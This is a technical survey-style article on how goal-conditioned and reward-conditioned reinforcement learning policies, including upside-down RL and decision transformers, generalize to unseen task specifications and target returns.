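# Generalization of goal-conditioned and reward-conditioned policies to new task specifications

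## Policies that take their task as an input

Goal-conditioned and reward-conditioned policies are decision-making programs that take a description of their task as input, along with a view of their surroundings. They come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from numerical feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a program for one task, and a new task requires new training. A conditioned program can in principle switch tasks when a user types a different sentence, names a different location or asks for a higher score. However, it may not do the right thing for a request that never came up in training, and the request may not affect its behavior at all.

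At each step, the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The agent then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. One run from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode or part of one. Many authors discount it by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, with γ slightly below 1. A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. A value function V(s) is the expected return from s onward under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Cameras and other sensors often capture only part of the state, in which case the policy receives an observation instead. Below, s stands for whatever the policy receives.

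A conditioned policy, written π(a | s, z), takes as input both the state s and a specification z, which defines the task. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhu and Zhang, 2022) surveys the forms of specification that researchers have used, including coordinates, images, sentences and requested returns. The cases in the following sections use six forms.

| Specification z | Example of a request |
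|---|---|
| Target return | Collect 300 more points, sometimes within a time limit |
| Goal state | Bring the puck to these coordinates |
| Formula | Reach the key, then the door, and never touch the lava |
| Reward function | One point for each apple, minus one for each collision |
| Quality label | Act as in the recordings that people rated highly |
| Instruction | "Put the bowl in the sink" |

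When z is a goal, training usually aims to maximize the expected return averaged over a distribution of goals, as Liu and colleagues describe. A policy can do very well on this average and still fail completely on goals that have little or no weight in the distribution.

### Hindsight relabeling

Practicing every task separately would take a great deal of experience. Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) introduced an algorithm that gets around much of this. It keeps a table DG(s, a, g), an estimate of the number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent begins with action a. After a step that leads from s to s′, the algorithm applies the rule

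DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) DG(s, a, g) + α [1 + min over a′ of DG(s′, a′, g)],

where α is a learning rate. In a companion paper, Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, pointed out that the goal matters here only for bookkeeping. A step toward the kitchen takes the agent from s to s′ whatever the agent was after, so the same step can improve the estimates for the bedroom and the garage. With this "all-goals updating", the agent learned to reach changing goals from a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning required. The cost was an update for every possible goal at every step. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) reduces that cost for a finite set of goals with a network that outputs the values for all goals and actions together.

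A table of values cannot generalize because updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the table with a neural network V(s, g) that takes both state and goal as inputs. Nearby goals share weights, so the network produces an estimate even for a goal it was not trained on.

Two years later, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) turned Kaelbling's idea into a standard training technique in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net. The shot failed to score, but it would have been perfect if the net had been further to the right. The algorithm runs an episode with some goal g and stores each step with the reward for g. It then picks a goal that the episode did reach, such as its final state, recomputes the rewards for that goal,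 and stores those steps as well. The agent trains on both versions. Relabeling is valid because the goal influenced which actions the agent chose but not what those actions did to the environment.

In their simplest test, the state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the string matches a target. At 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an agent that explores at random will almost never see a different reward. Deep Q-learning, the neural-network form of Q-learning, solved the task up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 bits with it. Relabeling requires a way to work out which goal a given state satisfies. This is trivial when goals are positions or bit strings, but when they are sentences, a person or another model has to write a description that fits what happened.

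Relabeled data can be used for temporal-difference learning or supervised learning. Kaelbling, like Andrychowicz and colleagues, used temporal-difference learning, which learns the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next. Information can therefore pass backward along a trajectory and from one recorded trajectory to another, but training can become unstable because the targets contain the network's own changing estimates. Supervised learning treats each recorded action as the correct answer for the outcome that followed, and raises log π(a | s, z) with z set to that outcome. This outcome-conditioned imitation has fixed targets, but it does not compare the recorded action with a better one. *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) relied on it entirely, with no value function.

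### Four ways for a specification to be new

"Unseen" covers cases of very different difficulty. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish several of them with a physics example. In training, friction varies from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 uses values outside both training ranges. Their example concerns the environment, but the same distinctions apply to the task input z.

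If an agent's training included requests for 10 to 40 points and for 60 to 90, a request for 50 falls between the values it has seen, and a request for 200 falls beyond them. For a robot that has practiced "push the red block" and "lift the blue block", "lift the red block" is a new combination of familiar parts. Between and beyond make sense only for quantities with an order, not for categories such as "cup" and "bowl". Kirk and colleagues rank a wholly new category as probably the hardest case. They see no reason to expect standard methods to handle entirely unseen values correctly. Success would need something extra, such as knowledge from earlier training on related material or a network structure that suits the problem.

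Schaul and colleagues tested three of these in small grid worlds, training on known correct values. To test new combinations, they hid a share of the state-goal pairs, and the quality of the resulting behavior fell only gradually as more pairs went missing. They also trained on a random half of all goals and obtained useful behavior on the other half, which lay among the training goals. Finally, they trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested on goals in the fourth. Performance was 24% ± 8, on a scale where 0% is random movement and 100% is optimal. The network did this well partly because it processed goals and states with shared layers and had already been trained on the fourth room's locations as states.

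The remaining kind of novelty is conflict, which can occur even when every specification is familiar. A policy may receive a familiar instruction in a familiar scene that was always paired with a different instruction in training. It may also receive two specifications that are familiar separately but demand incompatible things. Unlike tests on matched pairs, tests on conflicts show which of two influences governs the policy.

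### Why a low training loss proves little

A robot might be trained on flawless demonstrations in two scenes, each with a cup and a bowl within reach. At the wooden table the instruction is always "pick up the cup", and at the white table it is always "pick up the bowl". One policy that fits this data grasps whichever object the instruction names. Another ignores the instruction and grasps the cup at the wooden table and the bowl at the white one. Both reproduce every demonstration exactly, so both have the lowest possible training loss. They behave differently only when given a counterfactual instruction, a feasible request that differs from the one paired with the scene in training, such as "pick up the bowl" at the wooden table.

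Information theory gives the general form. Entropy H measures uncertainty, here in bits. For the usual loss, the negative log-probability of the recorded action, the best achievable value is H(A | S, Z) with access to the specification and H(A | S) without it. The difference is the conditional mutual information between action and specification given the observation:

I(A; Z | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z) = H(Z | S) − H(Z | S, A) ≤ H(Z | S).

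In the two-scene example, the table determines the instruction, so H(Z | S) is zero, and so is the mutual information. The specification adds no information to the observation, so a policy can ignore it without performing worse.

A few exceptions in the data help only a little. Suppose that, at each table, one episode in a hundred has the other instruction, and treat an episode as a single choice of object. H(Z | S) is then about 0.08 bits, and attention to the words can lower the loss by at most that amount. If both instructions were equally common at each table, the limit would be one bit. *APT* (2026) states the same result for robot policies: if H(Z | S) is at most ε, the loss of the best policy without language is at most ε higher than that of the best policy with it.

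*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes the argument further and concludes that such data prevent a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image provides, which is too strong. Zero mutual information means that using the words does not lower the loss, but a policy that looks up the named object fits the data as well as one that ignores the instruction. Which policy the model learns must therefore depend on something other than the loss. *APT* argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, favors the policy without language because it is simpler. This is plausible for a network that starts from random weights, but it does not follow from the bound, and a network already trained on language may start out closer to the policy that uses the instruction. The experiments do show that the shortcut is available, since robot policies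 given no instructions came fairly close to the full model's training loss but failed almost every time in new scenes.

An instruction can also become redundant partway through an episode. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that a demonstration with hundreds of images has only one sentence of instruction. This imbalance can do harm because some images, such as one of a gripper closed around a cup, already indicate the task. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to identify which of ten tasks was under way from a robot policy's visual features. It did poorly while the arm was still approaching but was almost always right once the robot had grasped something, so the instruction added little information for most of the episode.

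*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) describes the same problem in models that receive a small set of examples for each new task. If one function can solve all the training tasks from the test input alone, the model can ignore the examples, and it then fails to adapt to a new task. Designers can prevent this by making the tasks mutually exclusive, for instance by shuffling labels. The equivalent for the robot is to record both instructions at both tables, so that a policy that ignores the words picks the wrong object half the time. A related ambiguity arises in the video game CoinRun, but between two goals instead of two inputs. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent could learn either to get the coin or to reach the end.

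### Changing only the specification

The basic test is to hold the observation fixed, change z, and see whether the actions change. Chen and colleagues do this for robots by sampling actions at a given state under each of several instructions and estimating I(A; L | S = s), where L is the instruction. The earlier formula is similar but describes the training data, while this one describes the policy under instructions that the experimenter chose. At either table, with both instructions equally likely, the policy that looks up the named object scores 1 bit and the policy that relies only on the table scores 0.

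However, mutual information doesn't measure whether actions change in the requested direction. A third policy that freezes whenever the words and the table disagree would also fit the training data perfectly and score 1 bit. Chen and colleagues report real cases in which different instructions produced different but wrong actions, and they treat mutual information as necessary but not sufficient for control by language. From here on, responsiveness means how far actions change in the requested direction when only the specification changes. For the robot, it could be how often the arm heads for the named object. For a policy given a target return, it is how much the obtained return rises when the target rises.

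Success and responsiveness to instructions are different measurements. A robot may respond to a request for the bowl by reaching for it, then fail by dropping it. It may also succeed every time someone asks for the cup at the wooden table without responding to the words. Chen and colleagues tested three robot models that each completed more than 90% of their tasks under a fixed instruction. When the instruction changed partway through, the models' average success rates on the new task were 25%, 30% and 40%. Across models and training methods, the information measure correlated with this success rate at 0.74.

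Those success rates still combine failures to follow the new instruction with failures to carry it out. Chen and colleagues assume that the models are competent in the states that each task's demonstrations visit, and attribute failures after a switch to poor control by language. But a robot already holding a bottle is in an unusual position for opening a drawer, and it might try and fail. Recording where the arm moves first after each switch would distinguish the robots that tried the new task from those that continued the old one.

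## Upside-down reinforcement learning and the score an agent is asked for

Upside-down reinforcement learning swaps the return and the action in the value function Q(s, a), so the network takes the return as an input and predicts the action. Schmidhuber outlined the idea in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019), and Srivastava and colleagues developed it into a practical algorithm. Their agent receives a command with two numbers, such as "collect 200 points in the next 100 steps". *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) lists the method among the first examples of an approach that decision transformers later popularized.

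### The behavior function

Let d be the desired return and h the desired horizon, the number of steps in which to obtain it. Srivastava and colleagues define the behavior function as a conditional probability:

B(a, s, d, h) = P(A = a | S = s, R = d),

where R is the return over the next h steps under the policy that produced the data. Of all the times the agent was in state s and went on to collect exactly d points in h steps, B is the share in which it began with action a. When states and actions are finite, B can come from simple counting:

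B(a, s, d, h) = N_a(s, d, h) / N(s, d, h).

N is the number of recorded segments that start in s, last h steps and add up to d points. N_a is the number of those that begin with a.

The example has four states. From s0, action a1 leads to s1 and earns 2 points, while a2 leads to s2 and earns 1 point. From s1, action a3 leads to s3 and loses 1 point. Episodes start in s0 or s1 and end in s2 or s3, so there are only three trajectories: s0 → s2, s0 → s1 → s3, and s1 → s3. Counting the segments of these trajectories gives the whole behavior function.

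| State | Desired return | Desired horizon | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 2 | 1 | a1 |
| s0 | 1 | 1 | a2 |
| s0 | 1 | 2 | a1 |
| s1 | −1 | 1 | a3 |

In the second and third rows, the state and desired score are the same, but the right action depends on the time available. Only a2 earns exactly 1 point in one step, while an agent with two steps has to earn 2 points and then lose one. If a2 also earned 2 points, two segments would match the first row, and each action would have a probability of one half.

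The table gives no action for a request for 3 points, because N is zero. In a continuous environment, almost every request has this problem because the agent rarely returns to exactly the same state. Srivastava and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate B. In their example, after a few hits at different speeds, an agent should be able to work out that a faster ball needs a harder hit. A network will also produce an action for 3 points, but nothing in the training ensures that the action is sensible. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the training objective does not constrain what a policy does when the requested return is far above any in the data. A separate difficulty arises when luck affects the outcome, and *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) concerns one form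 of it.

### The training loop

The agent has no demonstrations and must generate its own data. The loop works as follows, with the settings for the LunarLander task in brackets:

1. Fill a buffer with episodes of random actions (50 episodes).
2. Train the network on the buffer. Each training example takes a random step from a random episode, along with the reward collected from there to the end and the number of steps that remained. The network receives the state and these two numbers, and learns to predict the recorded action.
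3. Select the episodes with the highest returns (100 episodes). Set the desired horizon to their average length. Draw the desired return uniformly between M and M + S, where M is the mean of their returns and S the standard deviation.
4. Run new episodes with such commands (20 episodes), add them to the buffer, keep only the best (600 episodes), and return to step 2.

The algorithm updates the command after every step of an episode, subtracting the reward just received from the desired return and 1 from the desired horizon. An agent that has to collect 200 points in 100 steps and earns 5 on the first must then collect 195 in 99. If it loses 5 points instead, the desired return rises to 205, and a series of losses can push it above what is achievable. Srivastava and colleagues therefore cap the desired return during evaluation at an estimate of the maximum. Among common benchmarks, they saw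 this problem only in LunarLander.

Rising scores during training are weak evidence that an agent can meet requests beyond its data, even though the training loop keeps requesting high scores in order to get better ones. Schmidhuber had suggested requests as high as twice the largest reward ever achieved, but the range from M to M + S is far more cautious. Out of 100 episodes, several will normally score more than one standard deviation above the mean, so most requests in this range are for returns that the agent has already obtained. On the Swimmer task, the best settings used a single top episode. One return has no spread, so every exploratory command was for that same return. Improvement there must have come from random variation in the actions, or from a network that did better than the command required.

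### Results on four tasks

Srivastava and colleagues compared upside-down reinforcement learning with five standard algorithms on four simulated tasks, with 20 training runs for each algorithm on each task. One of the five was DQN, a form of deep Q-learning. The other four adjust a policy directly, with help from a learned value function.

| Task | Aim | Result for upside-down reinforcement learning |
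|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Land a spacecraft on a pad | Solved, with an average return above 200; similar to DQN, behind A2C |
| TakeCover | Dodge fireballs, for one point per step survived | Clearly ahead of DQN and A2C |
| Swimmer | Make a three-link robot swim forward | Ahead of TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | Balance a two-link pendulum on a cart | Much slower than TRPO, PPO and DDPG; most runs reached the maximum of about 9,300, but some failed |

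They then withheld all rewards until the last step of each episode. This makes temporal-difference learning difficult because information about the final reward has to travel back through the whole episode. Upside-down training doesn't depend on this, because every step has the episode's final total as its hindsight return. Among the standard algorithms, only a variant of A2C did well on the delayed version of LunarLander, and only with a few of the settings tried. Upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance on the delayed tasks. On the pendulum it improved, and came close to PPO's performance with ordinary rewards.

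### Asking one agent for different returns

Because the buffer holds only the best episodes, a policy that copied them and ignored the command could also score well. Srivastava and colleagues therefore varied the initial desired return given to trained agents and averaged the obtained return over 100 episodes at each value. For one LunarLander agent, the correlation between desired and obtained returns was about 0.98.

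This is good evidence of responsiveness. The agent could still get low scores on request, even though its later training consisted mostly of episodes with near-maximum returns. However, a correlation does not measure how close the requested and obtained scores are. An agent that always delivered half of what the command specified would have a correlation of 1. The agent had also obtained such low scores early in training, so the test mainly concerns whether it had forgotten how to get them. Schmidhuber had warned that discarding poor episodes could make an agent forget how to follow commands for low rewards.

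Several randomly chosen agents on LunarLander and its delayed version showed a strong correlation between the score requested and the score obtained. But some agents forgot how to match the request, or never learned to. One agent trained on the delayed version scored above 200 for most requests, and lower only when the request was very low. It differed from one of the responsive agents only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The two agents could not be told apart by their scores at high requests alone.

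A poor match between desired and obtained returns can also have other causes. In TakeCover, no agent can score below 200 because the fireballs take time to arrive, and high scores become steadily harder as more monsters appear. As the desired return rose, the spread of the obtained returns increased more than their average did. On LunarLander, the experimenters kept the horizon at its value from the end of training for every desired return. The agent may have rarely seen a low return paired with that horizon, even if each value was familiar on its own.

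A command can also be common in training even if the agent has never achieved it reliably, because the training loop draws commands from the best episodes and the typical episode can be far worse. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control*, Cardenas-Cartagena, Falzari and colleagues (2024) trained six kinds of model, including neural networks and random forests, for only 500 episodes each. They then tested the models on LunarLander using the commands that had been most common late in training. All six models had positive targets but obtained negative returns. The neural network averaged −157 points with a target of 49, and a random forest averaged −55 with a target of 57. On the easier CartPole task, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the same neural network averaged 199.9 with a target of 200.

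### Making the command hard to ignore

The simplest way to give a network a command is to append it to the state vector. Srivastava and colleagues found that this sometimes worked well, but results varied so much between runs that good settings were very hard to find. They argue that a network can easily learn very small weights for the command and still reduce its loss, especially early in training, when the data are not very diverse. Late in training, the command also becomes nearly redundant, because the buffer holds only good episodes and the state largely determines how much reward is still to come.

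With concatenation, the command c only adds a fixed amount to the input of each unit in the first layer. Srivastava and colleagues replaced this with layers in which the command multiplies the signal from the state. A gated layer computes

y = f(Vs + q) · σ(Uc + p),

where U and V are weight matrices, p and q are constants that the network learns, f is a standard nonlinear function, and σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The command thus controls how much of each unit's output passes through. A bilinear layer goes further and lets the command determine the weights themselves:

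y = f(W(c)s + b(c)),

where each entry of W(c) and b(c) is a linear function of the command plus a constant. All the constants start at zero. At first, therefore, information about the state can get through the layer only by way of weights that the command has set.

Gated layers make a network less likely to learn to ignore the command, but it still can. If the entries of U shrink to zero, the gate becomes constant and the command no longer affects the layer. The LunarLander agent that scored above 200 for most requests had a gated layer.

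Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, developed a very similar method at about the same time and reached the same conclusion about the architecture. On two simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, multiplication scored higher than concatenation in every comparison. They write that multiplication prevents the network from ignoring the target, but they compared only the scores. Varying the desired return for both designs would have tested this explanation directly.

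### Reward-conditioned policies

Kumar and colleagues derive their method from an optimization problem: find the policy with the highest expected return whose trajectories remain close to those in the data. Let p(τ, Z) be the probability of trajectory τ with return Z in the data. The solution is proportional to p(τ, Z) exp(Z/β), where a smaller β favors high returns more strongly. This splits into two parts:

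p*(τ | Z) = p(τ | Z) and p*(Z) ∝ p(Z) exp(Z/β).

In the first part, the policy learns to imitate the behavior that accompanied a given return in the data. All the improvement comes from the second part, which requests high returns more often. If a return never occurs in the data, p(Z) is zero and stays zero when multiplied by exp(Z/β), so the derivation supports requesting the best returns in the data but not higher ones. In practice, Kumar and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the targets and evaluate at one standard deviation above its mean, which may exceed the best recorded return. They acknowledge that the policies might sometimes generalize to higher returns and sometimes not.

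The simpler variant from Kumar and colleagues uses the return as its target. A second variant uses the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the average from that state. It requires a separate value function, but it did substantially better on every benchmark and reached 238 on LunarLander. Kumar and colleagues compare this with a score of about 150 for upside-down reinforcement learning, but that score comes from an early version of that work, and the later version scored above 200.

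Two of their results suggest that the target contributed less than the method's name implies. When they trained on a fixed dataset from a mediocre policy, the return variant scored about the same as plain imitation of all the data, which has no target. When they gave good actions more weight in training, the advantage variant performed about as well as advantage-weighted regression, which uses the same weighting but has no target input. They also plotted target values against obtained values and found them similar. However, they drew the targets from the distribution in use at that point in training, so the plot is weak evidence about requests outside that distribution.

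Srivastava and colleagues identified a likely weakness in the return variant. In training, the target for each step is the reward still to come, which usually falls as the episode goes on. When the policy acts, the target stays fixed for the whole episode. If every step earns one point, for example, states near the end of an episode always appear in training with low targets, but the acting policy reaches them with a high one. Training included such states and such targets, but never together. Lowering the target after every reward avoids this mismatch.

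### Requests for more or less than a given return

Schmidhuber also proposed commands such as "obtain more than this much reward". Hindsight provides training data for these too, because an episode that earned 100 points is a valid example of earning more than 50 or more than 75. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) tested the idea by adding a third number to the command, which indicates whether the return should be below, equal to or above the stated value. They created training examples by pairing past episodes at random and comparing their returns.

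The first test was a choice between six levers, where lever i always gives i points. When asked for an exact score, the trained policy nearly always chose the right lever. When asked for less than i points, it favored lever i − 1, the best one allowed. When asked for more than i points, it favored lever 6. In CartPole, exact requests again produced roughly the desired return, falling slightly short at the high end. Requests for more than some value produced returns only slightly above it, and requests for less produced returns far below it, almost the opposite of the lever results.

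All of these responses satisfy the command. A request for "more than 3" does not specify which higher lever to choose, so the agent's choice depended on its training data. With the levers, the agent always received requests for more, and its buffer held only 100 episodes, so high-return episodes came to dominate the buffer. In CartPole, the buffer had no limit and kept the early, poor episodes. Ashley and colleagues attribute the agents' different responses to this difference in training data. A user who wanted the highest possible score in CartPole and asked for "more than 100" would have got little more than 100.

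In *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022), Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues added to the command a position that the cart should stay close to. They drew training positions from the whole range between −1 and 1 and tested the agent on evenly spaced positions. The agent learned the task, but the test positions fell between ones it had practiced.

### Networks that produce policies

A difficulty remains even for familiar commands. Schmidhuber describes an agent that can pass an obstacle on the left (action 0) or on the right (action 1), with the same reward. A network that learns the average of the successful actions outputs 0.5 and drives straight into the obstacle. Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies*, consider this the main weakness of upside-down reinforcement learning in tasks like theirs. Their solution takes the bilinear layer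 to its logical conclusion: a generator network G receives the desired return c and outputs all the weights of a separate policy network. A second network V estimates the return of any policy from the actions it chooses in a set of test states. Training adjusts G to minimize

(V(G(c)) − c)².

Any policy that achieves the desired return is correct, so the generator doesn't need to average over different policies. The generated policy takes no command as input and stays the same for the whole episode. *Hyper-GoalNet* (2025) applies the same approach to robot arms, using an image of the goal instead of a desired return.

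On Swimmer and Hopper, the generator produced policies whose returns followed the command fairly reliably over the whole range. On InvertedPendulum and MountainCar, the returns jumped from low to high at a certain point. Faccio and colleagues note that intermediate returns can be hard or impossible to obtain, for example when reaching a goal brings one large reward. Such a jump can therefore be a property of the task rather than a failure of the generator to respond to the command.

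The generator reached a final return of 334 on Swimmer, compared with 78 for upside-down reinforcement learning. This overstates the difference, because Faccio and colleagues could not reproduce the original Swimmer result. They also found that, during training, asking for 20 points more than the best return so far worked better than asking for the best return itself. They interpret this as a sign that the generator generalizes across commands. But the gain was small, and the generator also improved when the commands never exceeded its best return, which suggests that random variation in the weights caused much of the progress.

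Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues (2025), in *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators*, removed the second network. Their generator learns directly from the weights of past policies, each labeled with the return it obtained. Averaging could again cause problems, since the average of two good sets of weights can be a bad policy. They report that this seldom happened, perhaps because the starting weights keep all the generated policies similar in structure. To keep the most common returns from dominating training, they group past policies by return and control how often training draws from each group. Over 20 runs, the method matched the earlier generator on Hopper, at about 2,070. It scored slightly lower on Swimmer (300 against 320) and took longer to reach the maximum on InvertedPendulum.

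Di Ventura and colleagues conclude that a trained generator can create policies for returns it has never seen. In their plots, the obtained return, averaged over five runs, rises closely with the commanded return. But they did not exclude any range of returns from training, and the groups cover low, medium and high scores. An unseen return of 1,510 on Hopper, for instance, may fall between training returns of 1,500 and 1,520. A stricter test would leave every policy that scored between 1,000 and 2,000 out of training and then request 1,500, or leave out everything above 1,500 and request 2,000.

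## Decision transformers and the return they are asked for

A decision transformer takes a target return as input, like an upside-down agent, but predicts actions with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, designed it for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. An upside-down agent can request a higher return, try for it and train on the result, but a decision transformer can learn about high and low returns only from the recordings.

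### How the model chooses an action

The model treats an episode as a sequence with three kinds of token:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, R̂₃, s₃, a₃, …

R̂ₜ is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the episode. In training, it is calculated from the rewards in the completed episode. Each kind of token has its own linear layer, which turns the token into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the time step. The network receives only the last K steps, or 3K tokens, because each step has a return-to-go, a state and an action. Chen and colleagues set K to 30 for three of the four Atari games they tested.

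The transformer combines these vectors through attention. For each token i, it compares a query vector with a key vector from every token j up to that point, and converts the similarities into weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The output is

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is a vector computed from token j. Since the weights have a fixed total, more weight on states leaves less for returns.

The model predicts each action aₜ from its output at the state token sₜ, where it has access to R̂ₜ but not to aₜ. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions, or the negative log-probability of the recorded action if actions are discrete. This is still outcome-conditioned imitation, but the model also conditions on recent steps.

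To run the model, the user chooses the target return R̂₁ and the environment supplies the initial state s₁. After each action, the program subtracts the reward received from the target before the next prediction, as in upside-down reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues presented the target as a way to select a level of skill, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and wrote that the model could generate actions that achieve the desired return. But their benchmark results measure how high a score the model could reach.

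### High scores with and without a target

Most tests of decision transformers use D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for simulated tasks. Its best-known tasks involve three running robots: the one-legged Hopper, and the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Each has several datasets. *Medium* contains a million steps from one partly trained policy, which reaches about a third of an expert's score. *Medium-replay* contains what an agent experienced on its way to that level, so its returns vary more. *Medium-expert* combines a million steps from the medium policy with a million from an expert. D4RL converts returns to scores with the formula

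score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return),

so random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. On HalfCheetah, this range covers returns from about −280 to 12,135.

Over the nine datasets for these robots, the decision transformer averaged 74.7 and plain imitation 46.4. CQL, a temporal-difference method that deliberately keeps its value estimates low, averaged 63.9. However, Chen and colleagues took CQL's scores from its original paper, which used an earlier version of the datasets. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) reran CQL on the later version, where it averaged 80.6 over the same nine datasets.

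Emmons and colleagues also found that the transformer was unnecessary for these scores. Their policy, RvS, is an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. It receives only the current state and, appended to it, a target for the average reward per step still to come. Over 12 robot datasets, including three from random policies, RvS averaged 54.7, against 57.0 for the decision transformer. Imitating the best 10% of episodes, with no target input, averaged 56.2.

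Given that last result, a high score alone does not show that the target controls the return. The target does matter in some tasks. On the Atari game Breakout, Chen and colleagues' transformer scored 268 with a target and 139 without one, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. To test whether the target controls the return, an experimenter has to request low and medium returns too, as Srivastava and colleagues did with agents trained by upside-down reinforcement learning.

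### Whether the obtained return follows the request

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, did this for the decision transformer and five other models. For each dataset, they requested returns in steps of 100 over the whole range from a score of 0 to a score of 100, and ran 30 episodes for each request. Their alignment error is the typical distance between the requested and obtained scores:

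M = √[(1/n) Σⱼ (obtained scoreⱼ − requested scoreⱼ)²].

The decision transformer had these errors, averaged over five training runs:

| Robot | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11.4 | 16.1 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 18.7 | 30.7 | 18.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.9 | 29.2 | 19.8 |

On HalfCheetah, the plotted returns barely changed with the requested return, and the errors are consistent with this. The measured error on the medium dataset was 29.2, close to the error of about 30 that a policy would have if it scored 43 for every request. A policy that matched every request up to 43 and then leveled off would have an error of about 25, because much of the requested range is above 43.

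The data may be partly responsible. One policy produced the whole medium dataset, so the return adds little information about which action to predict. This explanation is weaker for the medium-replay dataset, where returns vary more but the error was no lower.

The score a policy obtains can also jump abruptly as its target return increases. Emmons and colleagues varied the target for RvS on Walker2d's medium-expert dataset, where the returns cluster around two values, one for each of the policies that produced the data. A target of 100 led to a score of about 70, and a target of 110 led to about 105. The obtained scores matched the two clusters, with none in between, so the policy responds to its target only by switching between two behaviors it has copied. An intermediate score would require a way of walking that neither of the original policies used.

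Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, had already found poor control of the return on Ant, a four-legged robot, with a medium-replay dataset whose returns varied widely. They ran 100 episodes for each target return and tracked the return-to-go, which starts at the target and is reduced by each reward. It would end at zero if the robot collected exactly the target. For every target they tried, it ended far below zero, so the robot had collected much more than was asked for.

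They attribute this to attention. In the network's first layer, the state token used to predict the action gave most of its attention weight to other states and very little to returns. This is suggestive, but a small weight can still have a large effect if the vector it multiplies is large or later layers amplify it. The overshoot in the obtained returns is stronger evidence.

### Requests beyond the data

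With a flat response, the target return hardly affects the actions. A policy can also fail by responding to a target outside the data with poor actions. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nguyen, Zheng and Grover found that return-conditioned policies can do much worse when the user requests a higher return than any in the data. They traced the problem to both the quality of the data and the network architecture.

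A test at one extreme target can confuse the two failures, because an extreme target does not harm a policy that ignores it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, warn that targets that are too high or too low generally harm decision transformers. Yet they set a target of 7,200 for Hopper, more than twice the expert return of about 3,234, and their modified model still scored 111 on the medium-expert dataset. Either the model produced its best behavior in response to an impossible target, or the target had little effect on it. Scores at lower targets would distinguish these explanations.

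In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the best episodes from the medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, then requested returns below and above the highest one left. The decision transformer often missed its target where few recorded episodes had similar returns. When the requested return exceeds that maximum, a shortfall is harder to interpret because the return may be impossible to achieve.

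Researchers often try several target returns and keep the best. Emmons and colleagues settled on 110 for the medium-expert datasets and 40 for HalfCheetah's medium dataset. They point out that a truly offline setting does not allow this tuning, because each trial requires running the policy in the environment.

A model can also generate its own target return. In a demonstration by Chen and colleagues, an agent had to find the shortest path through a graph, losing one point per step, and the training data contained only random walks. The model learned to predict returns as well as actions. At each node, it generated the highest return it could and then a matching action, which produced optimal paths. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer (2022), which plays dozens of Atari games, similarly samples a return from its own predictions after shifting the probabilities toward high values. This keeps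 the target near returns the model has learned to predict. However, the method is designed to get high scores and doesn't help a user who wants a specific score, such as 50.

### Giving the return more influence in the network

Tanaka and colleagues' remedy, the return-aligned decision transformer, processes returns separately from states and actions. One added component is an attention layer in which states and actions provide the queries but only returns provide the keys and values. Its weights still add up to 1, but all of the weight now goes to returns. The other component computes two vectors, γ and β, from the current return and applies them to the state:

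s′ = (1 + γ) ⊙ LayerNorm(s) + β.

LayerNorm rescales the state vector to a standard size, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Actions go through the same operation. The request multiplies the signal from the state, as in the gated layers of upside-down reinforcement learning.

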